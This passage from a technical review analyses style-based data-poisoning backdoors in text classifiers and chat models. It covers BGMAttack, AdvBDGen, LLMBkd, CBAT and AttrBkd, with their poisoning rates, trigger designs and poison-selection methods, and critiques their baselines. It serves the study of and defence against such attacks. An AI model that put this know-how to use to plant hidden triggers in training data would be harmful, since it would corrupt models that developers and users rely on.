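| Romantic poetry | 68.58 | 86.01 | 79.45 |
| Shakespeare | 80.05 | 89.11 | 85.03 |

BERT's figure lies between the two accuracies in every row, which suggests that it is an accuracy too. Both GPT models were more accurate on Shakespearean reviews than on biblical or poetic ones, and BERT's figure is also highest for Shakespeare. If that figure were the attacker's success rate, BERT would have done worst on the style the GPT models classified most accurately.

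The test set may also have mistakenly included texts that already belonged to the target class, which a normal model should label that way. The four printed examples of changed labels hint at this, because two have the poison label "positive" and two have "negative", although the attack has a single target. But this mistake can't fully explain the AG News result. Even if a quarter of the stories were about world affairs and the model got all of them right, it would still have to label 78% of the others "world" to reach 83.27%.

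### What the true baseline might be

*WeDef* (2022), a paper on defences, shows that in a two-class task, an unpoisoned model's attack success rate equals one minus its accuracy on the same items. If 79.98% is an accuracy, the real baseline would therefore be a success rate of about 20%. This estimate is rough because the 79.98% would cover all restyled reviews, and accuracy may differ between negative and positive ones.

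An independent experiment points to a similar number. *BITE* trained BERT on SST-2 with 1% of the training data rewritten in biblical style, all of it correctly labelled. The model labelled 17.0% of the restyled negative reviews positive, and a larger version of BERT labelled 16.3% positive. Neither model was an unpoisoned control, but poison that links biblical style to "positive" should raise the rate, which did reach 31.5% with 5% poisoning. An unpoisoned BERT should therefore score about 17% or less on these rewrites. A baseline of 80% seems unlikely, even allowing for differences in training and in the rewritten texts.

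Other work suggests that rewording alone does little damage. In an experiment by You and Lowd, poisoning with a language model's rewrites in no particular style produced a success rate of only 10.9%.

With a baseline of 17 to 20%, the biblical trigger adds about 75 points on SST-2, which is five times the difference Shen and colleagues reported and close to their result for the syntactic trigger. Their syntactic baseline of 25.46% is also better supported. In the *BITE* experiments, the attack on BERT with 1% correctly labelled syntactic poison succeeded 30.9% of the time, slightly above that baseline, as expected. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), which tries to remove backdoors by merging a poisoned model with others, reports that the syntactic trigger still succeeded 16 to 19% of the time on three larger models. Many of those successes could be ordinary errors on awkward sentences.

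The evidence on hate speech is less clear. In the *BITE* experiment, with 1% of the training data poisoned in biblical style, BERT missed 55.3% of the restyled hateful posts. With the syntactic trigger, it missed 78.3%. The experiment had no unpoisoned model for comparison, so it can't show how much of this the poison caused. The 55.3% is a rough upper limit on an unpoisoned model's error rate, well below the 89.55% in Shen and colleagues' table. But that error rate could still be high enough for ordinary errors to make up a large part of StyleBkd's 90.67%. An accuracy of 89.55% wouldn't rule this out either, because if hateful posts are a small minority of the test set, a model can miss most of them and still score well overall.

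### Why the control is still needed

Research on images shows that testing triggers on an unpoisoned model can considerably reduce the estimated effect of a backdoor. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses triggers that can mislead a classifier even without poisoning. They are small changes to an image, computed to push the classifier towards a chosen class. These triggers succeeded 41 to 76% of the time on unpoisoned models, depending on which network had generated them, and 82 to 97% of the time after 1% poisoning. The backdoor therefore added 34 percentage points on average, considerably less than the success rate on poisoned models alone would suggest.

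Papers on text don't always make this comparison. *SCOUT* (2025), which tests a defence, gives success rates of 96 to 99% for StyleBkd in a column headed "baseline", meaning a poisoned model without any defence. As worded, its definition of the success rate covers all inputs containing triggers, including those that already belong to the target class. A defence that brought the rate down to 20% might have removed the backdoor completely, but readers couldn't tell without the rate for an unpoisoned model.

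The false activation rate that Wei and colleagues recommend can show that a backdoor activates too easily, but not whether an unpoisoned model would also get the triggered texts wrong. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on image models, compares the same poisoned model's answers with and without the trigger. On handwritten digits, the attack appeared to succeed roughly 10% of the time, but the model already assigned about a tenth of the images to the target digit, and adding the trigger changed that share by only 0.04 percentage points. This comparison works well when the trigger is a small mark on an image. A style trigger also requires testing an unpoisoned model on the same restyled text, because restyling may make the text less familiar or change its meaning.

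Even that comparison is imperfect, because rewriting can reverse the meaning of poisoned training examples as well as test examples. An attack meant to use only correct labels then includes some wrong ones. You and Lowd suspect that this inflated the success of some older attacks. When seven students labelled a sample of syntactic rewrites, only 17.7% had the intended sentiment, compared with 92.9% of the original reviews. The sample may be unusually bad, because the researchers favoured poisoned examples that an unpoisoned classifier misclassified. Still, a model trained on such data might learn to classify clumsy rewrites as positive whatever their style, and the difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models would include that effect. To isolate the response to style, an experimenter would also have to test both models on plain paraphrases of the same negative reviews.

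## The rewriting habits of a particular model as the trigger

STRAP leaves its own traces in its output, whatever style it imitates. Some attacks rely on such traces alone. The attacker picks a rewriting system, such as a translation program or a chatbot, runs texts through it without asking for any named style, and lets the victim model learn to recognise the output. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, this often worked about as well as using biblical English as the trigger. In a 2026 retest with ChatGPT as the rewriter, however, most ordinary support tickets also triggered the backdoor in three of the four models.

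### Back-translation

In *KALLIMA*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) used Google Translate to turn English texts into Chinese and back. They expected the result to be more formal than the original, because developers train translation programs mainly on formal text such as news and Wikipedia. The Chinese version keeps few of the original's informal features, so the program supplies its own phrasing when it translates the text back into English.

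In their examples, the round-trip translation changed other tenses to the present, corrected prepositions and completed fragments, turning "But certainly hard to hate" into "but it's hard to hate". A model that scores formality gave the translated SST-2 reviews an average of 0.84, compared with 0.18 for the originals.

The table shows how often the resulting backdoor worked in BERT, in per cent. The second data set consists of social media posts, and the target label is "not offensive".

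| Data set | Mislabelled poison | Correctly labelled poison | Correctly labelled and harder to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.03 | 66.72 | 80.02 |
| Offensive posts | 92.06 | 88.11 | 93.24 |
| AG News | 78.60 | 32.83 | 71.58 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the words that mattered most to the classifier with near-synonyms before translating. In one review, for example, "friend" became "roommate". As in the earlier experiments on images, the harder examples made the network rely more on the trigger. The researchers poisoned 10% of the target class in SST-2 and AG News (5% and 2.5% of the whole training set, respectively) and 5% of the target class in the offensive posts.

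Mislabelled poisoned examples with rare words as the trigger had a 100% success rate on all three data sets, so back-translation is a weaker signal. Back-translation did worst on AG News, probably because news is already formal. Its success rate there rose above 90% only when the researchers poisoned 32% of the target class.

Besides formality, the network may also be responding to how much the translation program changes a text, including the mistakes it makes. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese with German as the intermediate language, again using Google Translate. The backdoor worked less well with German on all five of their data sets, reaching 68.97% on SST-2, compared with 84.54% for Chinese, and 88.25% on AG News, compared with 95.12%. German is closer to English, and texts translated through it kept more of their original wording.

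Some of the translation mistakes in Li and colleagues' examples are large. "Lame horror flicks" came back from Chinese as "the horror movie of LA feet", and a complaint about "obnoxious pricks" came back as "These annoying stabbing the worst customer experience!" The insult in the second example is now hard to recognise, so a classifier could miss it even without a backdoor. Neither paper's table of results includes an unpoisoned model's success rate on the translated texts, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. This is most uncertain for the offensive posts, because the translator may soften an insult enough that the post is no longer offensive.

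### ChatGPT as the rewriter

The main attack in Li and colleagues' paper, BGMAttack, uses a chatbot instead of a translator. BGM stands for "blackbox generative model", because the attacker needs only the chatbot's output, not access to its workings. The attacker also has no control over how the victim trains the classifier.

The researchers took about 30% of the training texts in the class they wanted misclassified, or roughly 15% of the whole training set. They had ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) paraphrase these texts heavily while keeping their sentiment and length. They discarded paraphrases with repeated phrases or very high perplexity and gave the rest the target label. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker has ChatGPT paraphrase a new text.

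Li and colleagues describe the trigger as the chatbot's conditional probabilities, meaning how likely it is to choose each word given what came before. A single word reveals very little, but the evidence adds up over a text. If G is the chatbot and H stands for human writers, the total evidence that G wrote the words w₁ to wₙ is

Σ log [ P_G(wᵢ | earlier words) / P_H(wᵢ | earlier words) ]

When n is large, the sum can be large even if each term is tiny, so the trigger should work better on longer texts. The results for BERT fit this. All columns except the second are percentages. The last column shows the success rate after the researchers trained the backdoored model for three more passes through clean data.

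| Data set | Average length in words | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned model in brackets) | Success rate after more clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 90.24 | 86.44 (91.87) | 56.14 |
| AG News | 38 | 98.19 | 92.09 (93.50) | 84.67 |
| Amazon reviews | 79 | 99.36 | 95.27 (95.44) | 92.81 |
| Yelp reviews | 136 | 99.46 | 96.14 (96.73) | 96.54 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 99.48 | 92.55 (94.01) | 87.97 |

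On SST-2, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points, a larger drop than biblical style caused. BERT apparently couldn't always distinguish a 19-word paraphrase from an ordinary review. On the Amazon reviews, the drop was negligible. The attack also worked at lower poisoning rates, with a success rate of 91.02% on AG News at a rate of 3%.

The paraphrases scored very well on automatic measures of quality. Averaged over the five data sets, their perplexity was 37.6, compared with 141.5 for back-translated texts and 92.4 for the human originals. A grammar checker found 1.15 errors per text, against 5.9 in the originals. A filter that removes strange or clumsy text would therefore be more likely to remove the originals than the paraphrases. But a defender could just as easily look for text that is too smooth, with unusually low perplexity.

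These scores are also little guide to how the text sounds to a person. ChatGPT rewrote an Amazon customer's complaint about a supposedly silver item, "Turned my finger green!!!!!!", as "my digit acquired a green hue!" It changed the verdict "now it's just tired" to "Presently, it is only fatigued." Li and colleagues concede that most of their evidence for stealth comes from automatic measures and that independent tests with human readers are still needed.

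### What the classifier may have recognised

Li and colleagues checked whether the poisoned data contained an unusual mix of sentence patterns. They compared the patterns in the training data with those in 1,000 clean examples using cross-entropy, which is higher when the two differ more. On SST-2, the cross-entropy was 1.65 for clean training data and 1.64 for data poisoned with ChatGPT's paraphrases. The syntactic attack, which forces every text into one pattern, raised it to 1.73. By this coarse measure, ChatGPT's paraphrases have no distinctive sentence pattern, but the test doesn't identify what BERT learned.

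The trigger could be a trivial formatting difference in some cases. SST-2 stores its reviews in lower case with spaces before punctuation, while the published ChatGPT paraphrases have normal capitals and spacing. Unless the software converts everything to lower case first, a classifier could recognise the paraphrases by their capital letters.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with BART, an older model that they used as a summariser. The attack still succeeded on 90 to 99% of texts, but BART often destroyed their content. It turned a news item about union talks at a car-parts firm into a remark about an unnamed company's "secrecy". The high success rate means very little here, because without the content the classifier has little to use except the traces of BART, and the attacker no longer has a message to get past it.

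Better evidence about the traces comes from outside the literature on backdoors. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on further answers. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier built on BERT reached 91.1%.

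The traces are mostly in the choice of words. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer into random order, the accuracy of identifying the model hardly fell. The models often open with particular phrases, such as "Certainly!", and the first token (a word or part of one) was enough to identify the model about half the time. Word choice does not explain all of the difference, since accuracy stayed above 90% after another language model rephrased or translated the answers.

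These models could answer freely, whereas a paraphraser has to keep to someone else's content, which leaves less room for habit. Still, the result makes it plausible that BERT recognised ChatGPT's text largely by its vocabulary. A classifier that counts words like "presently", "fatigued" and "acquired" would have done well on the published examples.

### AdvBDGen, a paraphraser trained to be recognised

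BGMAttack uses the chatbot's existing rewriting habits as the trigger. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a paraphraser to develop habits that a victim model will learn to detect. Its target is a chat model, which is harder to attack than a film-review classifier. Developers often make a chat model safer by training it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The attacker rewrites a few of the prompts with the paraphraser and switches which answer is marked as better, so that the model learns to give harmful answers when a prompt carries the trigger.

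Rephrasing prompts in an ordinary informal style with a language model did not reliably install the backdoor when the researchers poisoned only 1 to 5% of the training data. Even a fixed phrase succeeded only 58% of the time at a 3% poisoning rate, compared with 89% in a classification task.

Their method trains three models together. A generator rewrites prompts, and two discriminators try to tell rewritten prompts from clean ones. The strong discriminator has 7 billion parameters and stands in for the victim. The weak one has 1.1 billion. For an original prompt p and a rewrite p′, the generator's score is

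score = s(p′, p) − α·d_strong(p′) + β·d_weak(p′)

where s measures how close the two are in meaning, d_strong and d_weak are the discriminators' errors, and α and β are weights. (The formula printed in the paper has the last two signs reversed, which contradicts its own explanation.) The generator produces two rewrites at a time and learns to prefer the one with the higher score.

The weak discriminator is there to stop the generator from adding the same string to every prompt, as it did when there was only one discriminator. Such a string is easy to recognise, but also easy for a defender to find. The weak discriminator is a small model that learns the string quickly, and the generator loses points when it does. The generator therefore scores best with a pattern that the larger model can learn and the smaller one can't, or can only learn more slowly.

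At a poisoning rate of 3%, the rewrites worked about as well as a fixed phrase. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim model, because triggers developed against Mistral 7B also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers could also make the informal style effective by giving the paraphraser the same training.

Many different rewrites of a prompt can activate the backdoor. Pathmanathan and colleagues sampled 100 rewrites for each of 512 test prompts, and on average 40 to 60% of them worked, compared with 10 to 20% for the plain informal paraphraser. The triggers also survived translation into another language and back. Having many triggers helps an attacker because a defender who finds one has found only one of many. However, rewrites that the attacker never intended as triggers may also activate the backdoor.

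One of the paper's measures gives partial reassurance that ordinary prompts don't set off the backdoor. It compares how harmful the model's answers are to a rewritten prompt and to the original, and the difference would be small if both set off the backdoor. But the originals are unedited, so the measure doesn't cover prompts that an innocent user has rephrased with another assistant, which are the most likely to be mistaken for triggers.

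### The 2026 retest

Wei and colleagues tested BGMAttack's trigger on larger models that write free text. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of tasks for chat models, and fine-tuned four models to add the attacker's link whenever an instruction was paraphrased. They also tested the backdoored models on 200 customer support tickets, a kind of text not used in the training. Each cell shows the attack success rate on paraphrased inputs, followed by the false activation rate on ordinary ones, both in per cent.

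| Model | Alpaca instructions | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 45.5 / 2.0 | 92.5 / 73.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 17.0 / 1.0 | 54.5 / 15.0 |
| Phi-4 | 54.0 / 5.0 | 95.0 / 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 60.5 / 11.5 | 98.5 / 97.5 |

The backdoors had high success rates on the paraphrased tickets, but they also often fired on untouched ones. DeepSeek-14B added the link to 98.5% of the paraphrased tickets and 97.5% of the untouched ones, so the paraphrasing made almost no difference. The gap between the two rates was 8.5 points for Phi-4 and 19 for Mistral. LLaMA-3.1 had the largest gap, at 39.5 points, but its backdoor was also the least reliable. A biblical trigger, by comparison, succeeded on at least 97% of the tickets with it and misfired on at most 2.5% of those without it.

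The backdoor rarely fired on ordinary instructions (the Alpaca column), so the models had learned something about the paraphrases. But the training data did not require them to learn GPT-3.5's habits in particular. They only had to separate paraphrased instructions from the originals, and they could use any difference between the two, such as longer words, fuller sentences or a more formal tone. A support ticket written in careful business English may have all of these. Sun and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, had to tell ChatGPT from four other chat models, so it could not rely on general polish.

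Some of the false activations may have occurred because the tickets were unfamiliar. LLaMA-3.1 with a different backdoor, triggered by the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", misfired on 36.5% of the tickets, though they presumably didn't contain that sentence. But unfamiliarity can't account for most of the false activations, since the biblical backdoor hardly ever misfired on the same tickets.

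Wei and colleagues also tried the trigger without fine-tuning, by putting the rule and a few examples in a hidden system prompt. GPT-4 then added the link to 41.5% of the paraphrased tickets and 2.0% of the ordinary ones. Although GPT-3.5 had written the paraphrases, it added the link to only 28.5% of them and to 20.5% of the ordinary tickets. Most other triggers worked around 90% of the time on GPT-4. A model can evidently follow an instruction about biblical English because it can already recognize that style, while ChatGPT's way of paraphrasing is hard to learn from a few examples.

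### When many people use the same assistant

The original tests of BGMAttack could hardly have revealed this weakness because they measured clean accuracy on data sets from 2011 to 2015, which contain no reviews polished with ChatGPT.

In current text, many may have been. Suppose a share q of a shop's genuine complaints has been through the assistant that serves as the trigger. If the backdoor fires on a share a of those and a share b of the rest, then the false activation rate on complaints is

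q·a + (1 − q)·b

With q at 20%, a at 99% and b at 1%, the network would classify 20.6% of all complaints as praise, even though no attacker had sent any of them. Training the network to recognise one assistant more precisely would reduce b but not a, because the shop's customers and the attacker use the same assistant.

Assistants also make different people's writing more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a language model rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often judged the writers to be older, a large effect, and to have stronger moral concerns. If rewriting gives many writers similar prose, a backdoor that has learned to detect only general polish will also be triggered by text from users of other assistants.

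Widespread polishing should make such a backdoor harder to plant. If the clean training data already contains complaints that customers polished with ChatGPT, correctly labeled "negative", these contradict the poisoned examples. They weaken the association between ChatGPT's habits and the "positive" label, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples to outweigh them. But widespread polishing also means that a batch of machine-paraphrased reviews no longer looks suspicious in itself.

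The attacker also depends on a product that someone else controls. Li and colleagues list ChatGPT's changing versions as a limitation, and they planned to release their paraphrases because a later version might not reproduce them. How much a new version matters probably depends on how closely it resembles the old one. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 and reached only 59.8% accuracy, so related models share many but not all habits.

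AdvBDGen avoids both difficulties, since the attacker owns the generator and nobody else writes with it. Its training also included some rewritten prompts that the discriminators had to class as clean, which discourages them from treating every paraphrase as a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker could still install the backdoor with fewer such examples in the poisoned data. AdvBDGen takes more work than BGMAttack, because the attacker has to train three models on six professional graphics cards, while BGMAttack needs only access to a chatbot.

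## Correctly labelled poison in any style a language model can write

BGMAttack's poisoned examples have wrong labels. LLMBkd, which You and colleagues presented in 2023, also requires only a chatbot, but its labels are meant to be correct. The attacker asks the chatbot to rewrite a text in a named style and make its content fit the target label. Adding 69 such reviews in a biblical style to the 6,920 in SST-2 produced a classifier that labelled 92% of negative reviews in that style "positive".

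### Why correct labels make the attack harder

As in the image experiments, a network can classify correctly labelled poison by its content alone, so it gains very little by also learning the trigger.

The size of this effect follows from the way networks learn. If p is the probability that the network gives to the label in the training data, the usual loss is −log p, and the example pushes up the network's score for that label with a strength of

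1 − p

Biblical praise with p = 0.98 gives a push of 0.02. A biblical complaint mislabelled "positive", with p = 0.05, gives a push of 0.95, almost fifty times as much. Because the clean reviews train the network to classify complaints as negative, it can't fit the wrong label using the content and has to use the style.

An attacker can make up for weak examples by adding more of them. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that this takes up to ten times as much poison as an attack that changes the labels.

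### Asking for a style

StyleBkd needs a collection of texts and a model trained on them for each new style. LLMBkd replaces both with a request to GPT-3.5. You et al. tested 14 styles, including the language of lawyers, politicians and 1940s gangster films, and Generation Z slang. Rewriting more than 10,000 film reviews in each of the 14 styles cost about $56 with the cheaper of two GPT-3.5 models. Adding examples of the style to the request made the poison slightly weaker, perhaps because a handful of examples covers only part of a style's range.

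The researchers also specified the content in the request. For reviews, they asked for a mildly positive rewrite for training, even if the original was a complaint, and a negative one for testing. For abusive posts, they asked for harmless text for training and extremely toxic text for testing. A rewrite can't easily change the topic of a news story, so for news they started with stories that already had the target label.

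This largely resolves one doubt about StyleBkd, whose rewrites sometimes lost the insult that made a review negative. GPT-3.5 can make the same mistake when the prompt doesn't specify the sentiment. When asked to write like a sheep, it turned a complaint about a film with "little humor" into a promise of "lots of wooly humor".

You et al. also changed the capitalization and spacing of the rewritten reviews to match SST-2, so the classifier couldn't use the formatting difference that may have helped BGMAttack.

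### Choosing the poison that an unpoisoned model gets wrong

An attacker with plenty of rewritten texts can pick the ones that will teach the victim most. In the method that You and colleagues call poison selection, the attacker first trains an unpoisoned classifier of the same type as the victim. This stand-in then gives each candidate x∗ a score:

score(x∗) = probability of the target label, given x∗

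The attacker inserts the candidates with the lowest scores. These are the texts the stand-in misclassifies, followed by those it barely classifies correctly. The attacker has to know the victim model's type but not its parameters.

A low score means a large 1 − p, so these examples cause large updates to the victim model during training. The network associates their content with the wrong label, but they share a style, so learning the style is the easiest way to reduce the loss on all of them at once. Chen and colleagues had used the same principle in KALLIMA, but they made their examples harder by swapping words, while LLMBkd selects examples that are already hard.

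Selection can also favour reviews with wrong labels, because a classifier that scores a supposedly positive review as negative is sometimes right. The lowest-scoring reviews therefore tend to include more failed rewrites and more reviews that were mislabelled originally. You and Lowd had students label reviews from an attack that used selection and inserted a sentence into each review. Only 69.2% had the intended sentiment, compared with 92.9% of clean reviews. The inserted sentence, about watching a 3D film, is unlikely to turn praise into criticism, so selection may well explain part of the gap, although the sample had at most 20 reviews per attack.

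*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) tested the idea independently on 48 combinations of network, data set and attack, with 2% poison. Choosing the examples with the lowest scores, rather than at random, raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7%. This gain is somewhat inflated. In six of the random-choice runs, the success rate was zero and clean accuracy was 86.0% or 49.9%, which suggests that training failed and the classifier gave every text the same label. Without those six combinations, the averages are 48.2% and 67.7%.

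The benefit of selection varied a lot for biblical text from STRAP. In Kirci and Gursoy's tests on BERT, selection raised the success rate from 81.7% to 99.0% on long film reviews but only from 28.0% to 30.7% on SST-2. You et al. found a much larger gain on SST-2, from 19.1% to 45.0%. This may be because Kirci and Gursoy scored the original reviews and then restyled them, whereas You et al. scored the restyled versions. A review that is hard to classify in its original wording may be easy to classify after restyling.

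The stand-in model doesn't have to match the victim exactly. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, examples chosen using BERT produced a 90.3% success rate against RoBERTa on the long reviews, while examples chosen using an LSTM, an older kind of network, produced 5.0%.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, report that LLMBkd's selection method works only with correct labels and does much worse with mislabelled poison. Mislabelled examples already contradict their labels, which explains at least why the method doesn't help with them.

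### How LLMBkd compares with other triggers

The table shows attack success rates in per cent for RoBERTa, at a poisoning rate of 1% relative to the clean data. You et al. ran every attack with poison that was meant to be correctly labelled, although the four rival attacks were designed for mislabelled poison. All columns except the first use selection. HSOL is a collection of tweets, some of them abusive, and ToxiGen contains subtler hate speech written by a language model. The target label for both is "non-toxic".

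| Trigger | SST-2, no selection | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter pair | 6.9 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 27.6 | 77.2 |
| Inserted sentence | 19.2 | 86.1 | 99.3 | 89.8 | 100 |
| Syntactic pattern | 26.6 | 51.8 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 19.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 92.0 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| LLMBkd, Generation Z | – | 96.6 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
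| LLMBkd, sports commentator | – | 97.5 | 95.8 | 91.9 | 99.4 |
| LLMBkd, no named style | – | 39.7 | 85.4 | 50.3 | 96.1 |

LLMBkd's clearest advantage is on SST-2 without selection, where its biblical reviews worked nearly five times as often as StyleBkd's. This is probably because GPT-3.5 produces a much stronger style than STRAP, and a network can't learn a trigger that is missing from the poison. GPT-3.5 turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into a sentence beginning with "Lo". STRAP's biblical version of the same review has nothing archaic in it, and its tweet version is identical to the original.

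With selection, the inserted sentence is nearly as effective overall as LLMBkd. On AG News it did slightly better, even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 108 stories. Its success rate was 99.5%, compared with 98.7% for LLMBkd and 39.0% for StyleBkd.

You et al. state that LLMBkd with 1% poison matches or beats the other attacks with 5%, for all styles and data sets, but their own results contradict this. On SST-2, when LLMBkd rewrote reviews with no named style, it did worse than three of the four rival attacks at the same 1%.

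The ranking of triggers also depends on the set-up. Li, Zeng and colleagues describe style triggers as less effective than word triggers, but the rare letter pair barely works in the table. In Kirci and Gursoy's experiments on SST-2, with twice as much poison and no selection, rare letter pairs succeeded 93.1% of the time in BERT and 33.7% in RoBERTa. LLMBkd's biblical style was more consistent, succeeding at least 96% of the time on all four data sets in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another network of similar size.

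The backdoors did little damage to ordinary performance. Clean accuracy fell by at most half a point on three of the data sets, and by 1.7 to 2.8 points on ToxiGen for the LLMBkd styles.

You et al. didn't test the triggered texts on an unpoisoned model, which matters most for HSOL. They concede that the HSOL classifier depends heavily on profanities, so it might miss a rewrite that expresses the same abuse politely, even without a backdoor. This could account for some of the 85.4% success rate for rewrites with no named style. On AG News, by contrast, an unpoisoned model would be unlikely to assign 96.1% of sports, business and technology stories to "world".

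### Whether rare styles work best

You and colleagues argue that a style works as a trigger when it differs enough from the styles in the clean data. The best test of this is the LLMBkd variant whose prompt names no style, because its only trigger is GPT-3.5's default style. This variant was the weakest on all four data sets. It did badly on ToxiGen, which another GPT model had generated, and on SST-2, where the researchers had matched the poison's formatting to the clean data. It did well on AG News, but You and colleagues describe no formatting correction there. You and Lowd later removed the capitalised headlines from the clean news stories because the rewritten ones had none.

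Generation Z slang also fits the explanation. It worked as often as biblical English on film reviews but about ten points less often on HSOL, whose tweets presumably already contain a lot of slang.

Nobody measured how rare each style was in the clean data. The closest substitute is MAUVE, a score for how much two collections of text resemble each other. On ToxiGen, rewrites with no named style were the most similar to the clean texts (0.163) and the least effective, while biblical ones were the least similar (0.021) and the most effective. On SST-2, all four styles scored 0.005 or 0.006, although their success rates ranged from 39.7% to 97.5%. You and Lowd repeated the comparison on SST-2 with Llama 3 as the rewriter and 5% poison. The plain rewrites scored 0.112 and succeeded 10.9% of the time, while the biblical ones scored 0.006 and succeeded 99.6% of the time. This last result supports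 the explanation, but You and Lowd consider MAUVE's values too small and erratic to mean much.

Rarity can't fully explain the success rates, because tweets reached only 26.1% on SST-2 with 1% poison and no selection, even though hashtags must be very rare in film reviews. In the published examples, GPT-3.5 adds a hashtag to only some tweets, and the others look much like any enthusiastic review. A trigger probably has to be present in nearly all the poisoned examples as well as rare elsewhere. Biblical English meets both conditions, since almost every sentence has a "behold" or a "doth". Tweets did much better with more poison and selection. You and Lowd give their success rate at 5% poison as 88.2% in one table and 95.9% in another.

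### Whether the labels were correct

You et al. first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the sentiment of the reviews. The workers' answers were little better than chance, matching the label on only 103 of 199 original SST-2 reviews. They then hired five graduate students to label 100 reviews of each kind and took the majority vote.

| Reviews | Judged to match the label |
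|---|---|
| Original SST-2 | 97 |
| LLMBkd, tweets | 100 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 98 |
| StyleBkd, tweets | 89 |
| Syntactic pattern | 80 |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 78 |

GPT-3.5's rewrites matched their labels at least as often as the originals did, probably because GPT-3.5 writes complete sentences, while SST-2 contains fragments whose sentiment is unclear. Mislabelled poison is therefore unlikely to explain LLMBkd's high success rate without selection, but this is less certain with selection. In You and Lowd's later check, 86.7% of Llama 3's biblical reviews had the right sentiment, though that sample was also tiny.

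### CBAT, a rewriting model trained on a few examples

Zhao, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Language Models*, built CBAT, an attack that also uses correct labels and a text style as the trigger. But in CBAT the attacker builds a dedicated rewriting model through prompt tuning, which adapts an existing language model to a task with only a few examples.

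This puts CBAT between STRAP, which needs a large collection of text in each style, and LLMBkd, which needs no training. As with AdvBDGen, the attacker owns the rewriting model and doesn't depend on a company's chatbot. Zhao and colleagues report that CBAT did better than other clean-label attacks that insert nothing into the text. They also proposed a defence that looks for poison among the training examples with the lowest loss. You and colleagues proposed REACT, which retrains the victim model on texts in the trigger style with other labels.

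### What later work has confirmed

LLMBkd was tested on victim models with 110 to 125 million parameters, which was small even for 2023. In 2025, You and Lowd confirmed the result for biblical style with a different rewriter, Llama 3, and on a new task, guessing the age group of a blog's author. With 5% poison and selection, the attack succeeded on nearly all triggered texts in each of their three data sets, compared with 66.5 to 90.1% for StyleBkd. But You and Lowd are two of LLMBkd's three inventors, and they used the same three victim models. Kirci and Gursoy's independent test covers selection but not styles written by a chatbot.

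Larger models can learn a biblical trigger, as Wei and colleagues found when they trained models to add a link to their answers. But their experiments don't settle how much correctly labelled poison a large classifier would need. The content of an ordinary answer doesn't predict an attacker's link, so the trigger is the only cue for adding it. In LLMBkd, the praise in a poisoned review already predicts its label, and a larger model, which is better at recognising praise, might learn even less from the style.

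## A single stylistic trait, and what human readers notice

Biblical English is a reliable trigger, but anyone reading through film reviews will notice "behold" and "verily". AttrBkd (short for "attribute backdoor"), an attack by You and Lowd, therefore has a language model rewrite reviews with only one trait of a register, such as old-fashioned diction or short, choppy sentences. It otherwise works like LLMBkd, with optional poison selection and labels that are meant to be correct.

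You and Lowd also asked people to look for the poisoned text. They suspected that earlier papers had overstated how stealthy their attacks were by relying mostly on automatic scores.

### From a register to one trait

Tweets show the difference most clearly. LLMBkd rewrote "routine, harmless diversion and little else" as a remark about "another distraction" followed by two hashtags. AttrBkd, using the trait of informal language and internet slang, produced "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it." This version has no hashtags and could come from almost any young reviewer.

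The change is smaller for the Bible style. In LLMBkd's version of one review, the director Campanella "did strike a balance most divine", while the version with old-fashioned diction begins "campanella doth strike the perfect chord". Another review with this trait contains "wherein" and "as in days of old". Archaic words are much of what makes biblical English recognisable, so this trait keeps the register-specific vocabulary that using a single trait was supposed to avoid.

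### Where the traits come from

The stylistic traits come mainly from existing attacks. The attacker has a chat model describe the style of some poisoned texts, uses software to group descriptions that mean nearly the same thing, and picks one of the most common. This method produced old-fashioned diction as the trait for LLMBkd's biblical-style reviews, and short, choppy sentences for the syntactic attack.

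A second source is a tool that scores texts for a fixed list of traits, which an attacker can use to look for traits that are rare in the clean data. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) built this tool, LISA, in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*. They had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts and trained smaller models on the descriptions. LISA gives a text 768 scores between 0 and 1, each an estimate of the probability that the text has a particular trait, such as "The author is using an emoji."

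When Patel and colleagues checked 2,000 of LISA's top-ranked traits, 10% were plainly wrong and another 6% rested on a misleading association. For example, LISA often reports two exclamation marks in excited texts that have none. The model behind it was also poor at recognising Early Modern English, with a correlation of 0.108 between its scores and the true labels. LISA may therefore rank a common trait as rare, or vice versa.

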